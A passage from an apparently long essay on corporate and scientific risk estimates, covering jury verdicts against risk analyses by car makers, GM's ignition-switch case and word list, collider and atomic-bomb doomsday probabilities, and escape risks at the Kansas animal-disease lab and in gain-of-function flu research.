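### Verdicts against other calculations

In a 1973 memo for General Motors (GM), the engineer Edward Ivey did a similar calculation. He also valued each death at $200,000, and concluded that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that a death "is really beyond value, subjectively". The memo resurfaced in a trial over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, in which six people were severely burned after a drunk driver hit them from behind. The victims' lawyers said GM could have moved the fuel tank somewhere safer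 for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

A jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over the death of a six-year-old boy, who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling.

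Viscusi thinks juries in such cases punish companies for having done a risk analysis at all. But a company that calculates a danger and leaves it in place has also shown that it knew about it. After an earlier trial over GM's fuel tanks, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew", meaning GM. In another case, a jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages against Ford after seeing a memo that recommended delaying safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The passage the court quoted included a figure for the savings but no estimate of deaths or price on a life. Ford would have gained little by leaving out the probabilities if it still wrote down the savings.

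These are also cases that Viscusi picked to make his point. He does not count the trials in which a risk analysis helped the company or made no difference. The announced awards can also overstate the danger to companies, since judges often reduce them. In a case about Ford's seat belts, a court threw out the punitive damages because NHTSA had found similar designs acceptable.

### Viscusi's experiment

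Real trials can't show what the same jury would have done without the memo. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, therefore gave a case about a car accident to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. All of them knew the accident had happened. Versions of the case differed in whether the company had analysed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement and, if so, how. In some versions the company followed the methods of government agencies and used a higher value of life.

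In law, a good analysis ought to help the company. A standard test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of an accident × harm the accident would do

Viscusi argues that if a sound analysis shows that the precaution costs more than this, the company should owe neither punitive damages nor compensation for negligence.

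The mock jurors did not treat the analysis as a defence. In one summary of the results, Viscusi writes that such analyses made punitive damages more frequent. In another, he claims only that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, a weaker finding that would still worry a company's lawyers. The jurors imposed a larger penalty when the company had put a higher value on life.

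Viscusi attributes this last result to anchoring, in which people who have no idea what a number should be start from one they have just seen. Jurors may also have a more sensible reason. A juror who wants the penalty to hurt might set it well above the value the company had put on a death, so that the company can't treat it as an ordinary cost. Under either explanation, the company that valued life more highly faced a larger penalty. This is a problem for Viscusi's 2015 advice that companies use much higher values of life, so he wants the law to protect companies that do such analyses.

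Viscusi ran two more experiments, which he describes in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002). In the first, mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the damages they awarded varied with how the analysis was presented. In the second, he gave mock jurors instructions for calculating economically efficient damages, and they either could not or would not follow them.

Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compared jurors with state judges and suggested that the judges had more accurate beliefs about risk and were less inclined to demand zero risk. Jurors made especially large mistakes in applying negligence rules when the accident was unlikely but the loss would be great.

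### How far to trust mock juries

MacCoun accepted the results for the sake of argument but doubted Viscusi's explanation, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Testing for this requires comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not, and all the participants in the car study knew it. MacCoun suggested instead that jurors' ideas of justice might conflict with risk analysis. If jurors think, for example, that weighing a person's life against money and then letting her die is worse than never having considered the danger, a better calculation will not protect the company.

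He also doubted that judges would do much better. At least two studies had found hindsight bias in professional judges, and Viscusi had compared judges with individual jurors, although juries decide as groups, which are somewhat less prone to the bias.

Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticised an earlier experiment by Reid Hastie and Viscusi about a railway that kept running trains over a dangerous stretch of track. Only some participants knew that an accident had followed. Lempert pointed out that the participants did not deliberate, whereas real jurors argue and compromise. This is also a fair objection to the car study, where each person judged alone. But deliberation may not help companies. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book that collects these and similar experiments, Feigenson lists among the book's main findings that awards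 became larger and more variable when mock jurors deliberated.

Lempert also argued that hindsight often improves a risk estimate. People understood the danger of launching the space shuttle in cold weather far better after Challenger exploded. A jury may therefore be right to revise its view of a risk after an accident, even if it is unfair to blame the company for not having known.

Exxon largely paid for this research after a jury ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Lempert thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the work for that reason, and vouched for Hastie's integrity. He worried more that a company can distort the evidence as a whole by choosing which good studies to fund.

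*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) makes the most damaging criticism of the book's experiments, which is that the mock trials were very brief and left out arguments a real defendant would make, including its own proposal for damages. In a real trial Ford could have called a witness to explain why it had valued lives in dollars and what the regulator wanted. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people dislike such calculations than of how much that dislike would cost a well-defended company.

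Vidmar compared the experiments with real verdicts in Florida. Between 1989 and 1998, Florida juries made about 23 punitive awards a year. Just over 7% were in product liability cases, or fewer than two a year, and more than three times as many were against impaired drivers. This suggests that a car maker's chance of punitive damages in any one case is small. Companies may still fear them, because one award of $4.8 billion could frighten a legal department for decades. The figures also leave out cases that the parties settled before they reached a jury.

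### The General Motors word list

In February 2014 GM began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. GM linked 13 deaths to the fault, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. GM had known about the switch for about a decade, and NHTSA fined it $35 million for failing to report the defect.

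AP's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* reports that the government also released a 2008 GM training document listing 68 words for staff to avoid in writing. The list included lurid terms such as "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also words an engineer could hardly do without, such as "safety" and "problem". GM warned that "defect" could be "regarded as a legal admission". ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* gives some of the replacements, including "issue, condition, matter" for a problem and "does not perform to design" for a defective part.

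This is good evidence that GM worried about how its documents would read in court, but weaker evidence that it avoided numbers. In the same guidance, GM told staff to write down engineering results and facts, which would presumably have included a failure rate from a test. But it also told them to leave out speculation and opinions, and an engineer might reasonably have thought that this ruled out an estimate of future deaths.

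GM staff were already careful about words before 2008, and they seem to have had regulators in mind as well as juries. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that staff wrote in a draft service bulletin that the cars could "stall", but GM removed the word before sending the bulletin to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005. GM had used the word in a notice to dealers that February, according to an extract from its internal inquiry published by the Center for Auto Safety (2016), so it was evidently willing to tell dealers about stalling, at least at first.

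GM did quantify one side of the decision. An engineering manager estimated in 2005 that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for machinery, and in 2007 GM put the cost of a recall at $100 million. Viscusi found no sign in the inquiry's report that anyone had estimated how many people the switch would kill. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $9.1 million per life, preventing 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million, which already exceeds the cost of the recall. (GM could not have known the number of deaths in 2007, but it could have tried to estimate it.)

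Viscusi suggests that GM's habits grew out of its defeats in court, although he concedes that nobody knows whether this is true. Other explanations are possible. GM classed the faulty switch as a matter of "convenience", and people do not estimate deaths from a fault they do not consider dangerous. In a statement on the Center for Auto Safety's website, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. According to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014), GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company might face punitive damages. If fear of juries had closely guided the company, those warnings should have got its attention.

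### The legal cost of not knowing

A company that never calculated a risk can still be liable for negligence if a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and taken a cheap precaution. Not knowing the risk mainly helps the company contest punitive damages, and even then a jury may find that failing to check was reckless.

The earlier example of the chemical plant shows when the law might discourage an owner from finding out whether her backup generator is faulty. If a new generator costs $30,000, she will replace a faulty one, so a free test helps her and gives a future jury nothing to hold against her. If a new one costs $300,000, she will keep the old one whatever the test shows. Suppose a bad result on file would then add $50,000 to the punitive damages she could expect to pay. She would still not replace the generator, and with a 10% chance that it is faulty, the free test would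 leave her 10% × $50,000 = $5,000 worse off. But the test would not put her at this disadvantage if a jury would punish her equally for never testing.

Fear of a jury should therefore discourage analysis mostly when the remedy is expensive. A better switch would have cost GM 90 cents a car, or less than $3 million for all 2.6 million cars it later recalled. In 2005 GM had a strong financial interest in finding out how dangerous the switch was, so a rational fear of litigation is a poor explanation for its failure to do so. It better explains the later delay, when the remedy had become a $100 million recall.

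Hiding an existing analysis also carries risks. In a case over the deaths of two students in a Ford Explorer, Ford handed over thousands of pages only after the trial had begun (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Ford won the verdict, but the judge threw it out, ordered a new trial and told Ford to pay more than $200,000 of the other side's expenses. Ford appealed.

### From car fires to rare catastrophes

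None of these cases involved a rare catastrophe. Car fires killed people every year, so the companies could count past deaths, and hardly anyone objected that there was too little data for a meaningful number. The argument in court was about whether the companies should have spent a few dollars per car to prevent more deaths. Much of the outrage was about putting a price on a life, which an organisation can avoid doing by publishing only a probability.

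An agency or company that estimates a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and goes ahead could face the same reaction, that "they knew", because it has left written proof that it was aware of the risk. Viscusi found that jurors made their worst mistakes with unlikely but very large losses, which would give the organisation more reason to worry.

However, a court can only punish a company after a disaster, which probably won't happen. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and would bring $5 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, and a manager who stays for ten years has about a 99.9% chance of never facing the trial. By contrast, a car maker that sells millions of slightly dangerous cars will almost certainly be sued. A large enough catastrophe would also bankrupt the company, so extra damages would make little difference to its owners. Fear of a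 jury is therefore a weaker reason to avoid estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe than to avoid estimating deaths from a fuel tank. The legal danger is greater if opponents can use the estimate to get a permit revoked or a project stopped before anything has gone wrong, but the jury experiments did not test that situation.

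## Physicists asked whether an experiment could destroy the world

Physicists asked whether an experiment might destroy the Earth have had much less evidence than car makers, who could count past fires, or NASA's engineers, who could count engine failures on test stands. No such disaster has ever happened, and there are no near misses to count. A probabilistic risk assessment is little help, because the doubt concerns the laws of nature rather than the reliability of pumps and valves. If the accepted laws are right, the chance of disaster may be exactly zero. The technical objection is therefore stronger here than it was for NASA, TEPCO or the car makers.

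### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues who were planning the atomic bomb whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. They decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger, as Wiescher and Langanke report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). The physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was very unlikely to spread, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

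The famous number comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly*. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, writes that Compton put the odds at slightly less than one in three million. But Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, quotes Buck's own paragraph, which has "three in one million", a risk nine times as high. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives the higher figure. Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had exceeded that limit, but Buck reported that calculation had put it slightly below.

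Probably no one made such a calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that one could not derive a probability from the main technical analysis, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote a year after Trinity. They compared the energy produced by fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot air would radiate away, and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. The losses were always larger. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments appear in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), the lowest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb could make the air. Like the safety factors that NASA's engineers used, this ratio cannot be turned into a probability. The three physicists also conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated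 way, and that further work was highly desirable.

Bethe disputed Compton's figure twice, and his two accounts are not quite consistent. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck. That is plausible, though people often don't correct magazine articles. On any of these accounts, there is no known calculation behind the number that some people now hold up as a model for AI companies.

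Bethe's language also became firmer. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", Time reported. By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it had never worried him at Trinity. Better evidence explains some of this. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 analysis had assumed. But Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

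### Cosmic rays and the colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven, an American government laboratory, was finishing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes heavy nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A letter to Scientific American suggested the collider might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel prize, dismissed this in his reply but mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of themselves. He called such a disaster "not plausible". The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and Brookhaven appointed a committee of physicists, including Wilczek, to look into the risk.

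A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it were negatively charged (positive lumps would repel ordinary nuclei), and the collider could make such lumps. One of them would then have to survive slowing down and keep absorbing nuclei. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the committee thought that theory alone "firmly excluded" a catastrophe.

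The committee also had an argument that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions resemble those in the collider. If they produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer be there. But a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it makes flies on at great speed and has less chance to react, whereas the collider's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost stationary. A group that advised CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would slow down, end up in stars and destroy them, so the number of exploding stars astronomers see limits how often such strangelets can form.

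Both groups turned these arguments into upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years. Kent multiplied the bounds by the world population, then about 6 billion:

| Evidence and assumptions | Chance is at most about | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
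| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

### Why a tiny bound can be too weak

Few people worry about a 1 in 50 million chance of dying, which is roughly an American's yearly risk from sharks. But Kent argues that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people, and no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Yet regulators and insurers usually compare risks this way, and anyone who rejects the method needs another way to decide which risks are small enough to accept.

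Kent took a limit from British rules on radioactive waste. The rules told operators to go on reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, the same standard for 6 billion deaths gives:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000 a year

None of the published bounds came close to the level of risk Kent considered acceptable, even before he counted future generations. He concedes that the benefits of an experiment might justify a larger risk. But the laboratory, which had argued that the risk was negligible, would then have to argue that it was worth taking.

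The deaths in the table reflect upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The true risk could be zero, and Kent says it is if current theory is right. When a bound has to provide reassurance by itself, his test is whether one would go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that high. He deliberately did not consider whether the theoretical arguments were reassuring enough, so his paper does not show that RHIC was dangerous.

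The physicists misjudged their own figures. The CERN group inferred from its main bound that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But the bound allowed a risk of up to 1 in 50 million for each ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs, so the Earth's destruction at some point could be more likely than not. The Brookhaven committee's first paper implied a bound of 1 in 10,000 on its most cautious assumptions, and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

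Kent later guessed at how this happened. On those assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, whose chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), or practically nothing. This seems extremely reassuring. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be only one:

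chance that the Moon survives = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence, as the rule of three does, requires about three expected disasters, which makes each of the Moon bounds three times weaker.

After Kent's criticisms, the committee refined its calculations, dropped the reassuring phrase and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. It still considered the theoretical case sufficient. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it.

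### When the argument may be wrong

Even a very strong bound is only as good as the argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is not, and these cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

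P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is:

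P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation that cut the first term to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny, and the same allowance for error would hardly change a reported 10% chance of failure.

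Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN group's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

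Physicists have made serious mistakes in this kind of work. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The collider argument also had a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the argument's conclusion seems to hold.

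That matters for P(X|not A), the most doubtful number in the formula. A mistake in a safety argument does not make strange matter stable. If the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000, the total depends on this number as follows:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

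Nobody has a good way of choosing between these rows. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument. To stay within that limit, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. The assumption does not seem very bold for a disaster that requires several unlikely things to be true, but it is a judgement, and physicists can reasonably refuse to publish it as a measurement.

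A second argument can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The main fear about the LHC was that it would make black holes that "might linger" and grow, as Johnson (2009) describes in *The Black Hole Case*. Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered with a series of arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they did not, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach. But like the chemical plant's identical generators, arguments can share a cause of failure,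 and Kent warns that the astronomical evidence also depends on theory.

### What a laboratory should say

A laboratory could publish the total probability with the chance of error included. In the worked example, though, "one in a million" would come almost entirely from two guesses, and readers would probably take it for a measured risk. A range that shows the guesses would be more honest. The laboratory could instead publish a bound, which is easier to defend if it states its assumptions and somebody has already decided what bound would be good enough. Or it could say that there is no conceivable danger. Giddings and Mangano came close to this when they concluded, without giving a probability, that the black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

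CERN seems to have gone further, instructing officials not to call the probability very small but to say "that the probability is zero". CERN's Jos Engelen describes this instruction in Elizabeth Kolbert's 2007 New Yorker article, in a passage quoted by Devine (2007), a blogger married to Wilczek. This is second-hand evidence of an official's remark, not a written instruction, and it does not show who gave the order. The reason for the instruction is clearer, because Engelen had just called Wilczek "perhaps a bit naïve" for raising the strangelet disaster in public.

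It was reasonable to fear being misread. Wilczek had said "not plausible", yet the headline was about the end of the world. According to Devine, the magazine had cut his careful reply down to its most dramatic part. Some critics would have treated any figure above zero as a reason to stop. Lueptow, for example, wrote in Skeptic magazine's newsletter that zero was the only acceptable risk when the Earth was at stake. Writers have also repeated Compton's number for decades, sometimes wrongly, as though someone had calculated it.

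But "zero" also misleads, because it leaves out the chance that accepted physics is wrong. It is a fair value for P(X|A) if accepted physics forbids the disaster. A number doesn't always cause panic, either. Kent found no sign that Compton's estimate caused any controversy in 1959. Vague reassurance may not calm people. The physicists Glashow and Wilson, who thought RHIC safe, wrote that repeating "unlikely" "just isn't enough to assuage our fears".

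The laboratories also had a stake in the answer. A delay would have hurt Brookhaven, and the committee advised against one. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, which makes the CERN group's reassurance a little more credible, although CERN planned similar collisions. It is more telling that both groups readily published numbers while they thought the numbers were comforting, since doubts about weak data should have applied to "500 million years" as well.

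Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and wanted risk limits to be agreed before anyone proposed to run it. He and Ord and colleagues all suggested dividing the risk assessment between two teams, one to argue that the experiment was safe and the other to look for flaws in that argument.

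## Research funders and the risk of a pathogen escaping

Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help judge its risks before anyone ran it. The US Congress set a similar condition when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to build an animal disease laboratory in Kansas. Before DHS could spend money on construction, it had to assess the risk of a virus escaping and let an independent committee review its work. A few years later, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, faced a similar question about experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. The study it commissioned largely avoided stating an absolute probability.

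Both agencies had more evidence than the physicists did, because pathogens sometimes do escape. Foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory in 2007, and American laboratories report infected workers to the government. It is much harder to estimate how often an accident would turn into a catastrophe.

### The Kansas laboratory

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads extremely fast among cattle and pigs, and an outbreak can close a country's export markets. The United States has been free of it since 1929. The National Academies reported in 2010 that the government had kept research on the disease off the mainland since 1937 and did the work on Plum Island, near New York. In 2009 DHS chose to move the research to Manhattan, Kansas, in a major beef-producing region. Congress's auditors doubted that DHS had analysed the danger properly, so Congress withheld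 the construction money.

The law required a risk assessment that modelled how far the virus would spread after a spill, but it did not explicitly require an estimate of the chance of a spill. DHS at first proposed to study little besides the airborne spread of foot-and-mouth virus. The National Research Council's review committee persuaded it to study other routes, including contaminated objects, which turned out to be one of the two most dangerous routes. DHS might therefore have missed much of the risk under its original plan.

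In 2010 DHS wrote that the laboratory brought "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of someone introducing the disease from outside. According to *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, DHS had never estimated the risk from outside, so it had no basis for the comparison. It had also not added up its own figures over the laboratory's expected 50-year life. When the National Academies committee did this, the chance that an escape would infect animals outside the laboratory came to nearly 70%, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

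If the chance is the same every year, the yearly figure is:

1 − (1 − 0.70)^(1/50) ≈ 2.4%, or about 1 in 42

Much of the shock came from the change of unit. A risk of 1 in 42 a year is hard to call extremely low, but it does not sound like a disaster that will probably happen.

The 70% followed from DHS's inputs and was not the committee's own estimate. The committee thought the true risk could well be higher. DHS had left out the daily washing of the animal pens, for example, which would throw virus into the air and put a heavy load on the filters. It had also ignored the veterinary clinic next door and its sick animals, and had assumed that officials could cull between 120 and 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe.

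Congress ordered DHS to try again, and again withheld the money until a committee had reviewed the result. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) compares the two versions:

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 1 in 42 | About 1 in 45,000 |
| What the figure covers | An outbreak through either of the two likeliest routes | An accidental release through any of 142 events |
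| Likeliest causes | Contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

(The committee gives the later yearly figure as 1 in 46,000, presumably because 0.11% is rounded.)

The estimate had fallen by a factor of about 1,000, even though the new one covered far more kinds of accident.

### What moved the estimate

Part of the fall may have been real, because by 2012 the architects had finished 65% of the design and adopted many features of the newest high-containment laboratories. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* agreed that these features could reduce the risk of a virus escaping in air, solid waste or liquid waste. But it found no clear evidence that DHS had included the design changes in its calculations. For example, the architects had strengthened the building against tornadoes, but the risk analysts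 still assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus.

The committee attributed the rest of the fall to poor assumptions. The 2010 assessment had found human error to be the most likely cause of an escape, and the earlier committee had agreed. In 2012 DHS used very low rates of human error that did not seem to come from published research or experience. For at least one route, it assumed, with little justification, that its workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. DHS also treated all failures as independent, although one cause can produce several failures, just as a bad batch of fuel could stop both generators at the chemical plant.

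Errors like these multiply, so if three inputs are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, which is about the difference between the two assessments. The committee warned of this effect but did not claim that it explained the difference. It could not tell how much each assumption mattered, because DHS had not tested how changing the inputs affected the result.

The estimate for ordinary accidents fell even further than the total. According to the 2012 assessment, natural disasters were about 20 times as likely to release the virus as accidents in the laboratory's daily work. This leaves a chance of roughly 1 in a million a year for all spills, torn gloves and forgotten showers combined. Two years earlier, DHS's figures for just two kinds of ordinary accident had implied 1 in 42.

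The errors in DHS's estimate look more like optimism about staff combined with careless analysis than a deliberate attempt to secure funding, although pressure could have encouraged the optimism. DHS did have a motive to lower the estimate, since Congress could hardly have ignored a second figure of 70%, and the National Research Council committee doubted that better design accounted for all of the drop from the first. But the committee also found that DHS had overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. For earthquakes, DHS had used the wrong kind of shaking for a low building, which alone inflated the hazard by a factor of perhaps 20. These overstated hazards made up most of the 0.11%, and someone seeking the lowest possible number would have started by correcting them.

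There were few comparable laboratories to check the estimate against, but the committee considered risk analysis mature enough to handle the difficulties and called its expectations "customary and attainable". Although DHS was under orders from Congress, it produced a precise number only for a cattle disease. For the laboratory's most dangerous pathogens, Hendra and Nipah, two potentially fatal viruses that animals can pass to people, it gave a limited assessment, mostly in words. The committee was more forgiving about these, acknowledging that little information was available, but it still thought DHS had understated the risk by considering only the work with large animals.

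### What an agency might learn from Kansas

DHS got bad press for a high risk estimate and criticism for a low one, which might lead an agency's press office to conclude that it is safer not to publish. DHS had described the risk as "extremely low", but Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) reported that the department's own assessment indicated a risk of nearly 70%. When DHS later produced a very low estimate, the committee called it an insufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks.

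Requiring DHS to show its figures was useful because outsiders could add them up, notice the missing routes and challenge the error rates. They could have done none of this with the words "extremely low". The government eventually built the laboratory despite the 70% figure. DHS would have done better to publish the 50-year figure itself, with a range and the assumptions that affected it most, because anyone who publishes yearly figures should expect others to calculate the long-term risk from them.

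### Two estimates for the influenza experiments

The NIH's critics worried about experiments in which scientists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which develop many of the same flu symptoms as people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, led one of the best-known studies. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might let bird flu cause a pandemic, but opponents feared that the altered virus would itself cause one.

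For a time, only opponents of gain-of-function experiments offered numbers, while supporters, who knew the laboratories best, used verbal substitution. In CIDRAP's commentary *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), the opponents complained that, to their knowledge, no supporter had proposed an alternative to their estimate "other than the qualitative description 'safe.'"

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how one might estimate the risk:

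chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

The estimate used two sources for the rate of laboratory infections. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. A government institute had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% a year for each full-time worker. In simple models, the chance that an infection would spread worldwide was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the infection rates by this chance gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory, or 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker.

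Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated the deaths by assuming that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics did, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They report 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the lower figure seems to be a slip, since 1% of 24% of 7 billion people is about 17 million. Their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year fits the corrected figure.

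They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. For instance, it might be too high because many laboratories doing this work had better protection than average, and too low because the laboratory count they divided by included laboratories at other safety levels, which made infections look rarer.

Fouchier answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years, and noted for comparison that the Earth is 5 billion years old.

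### Where the gap comes from

Expressed per worker, Fouchier's estimate is about 2 billion times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The difference can be broken down exactly, because he started from the same method and reduced the inputs one at a time:

| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers are infected less than once in 70,000 years, not once in 100 | 700 | No viral infections in the American reports |
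| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination | 3 | Effectiveness in the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Clinical studies |
| A treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | His assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Ferret experiments |

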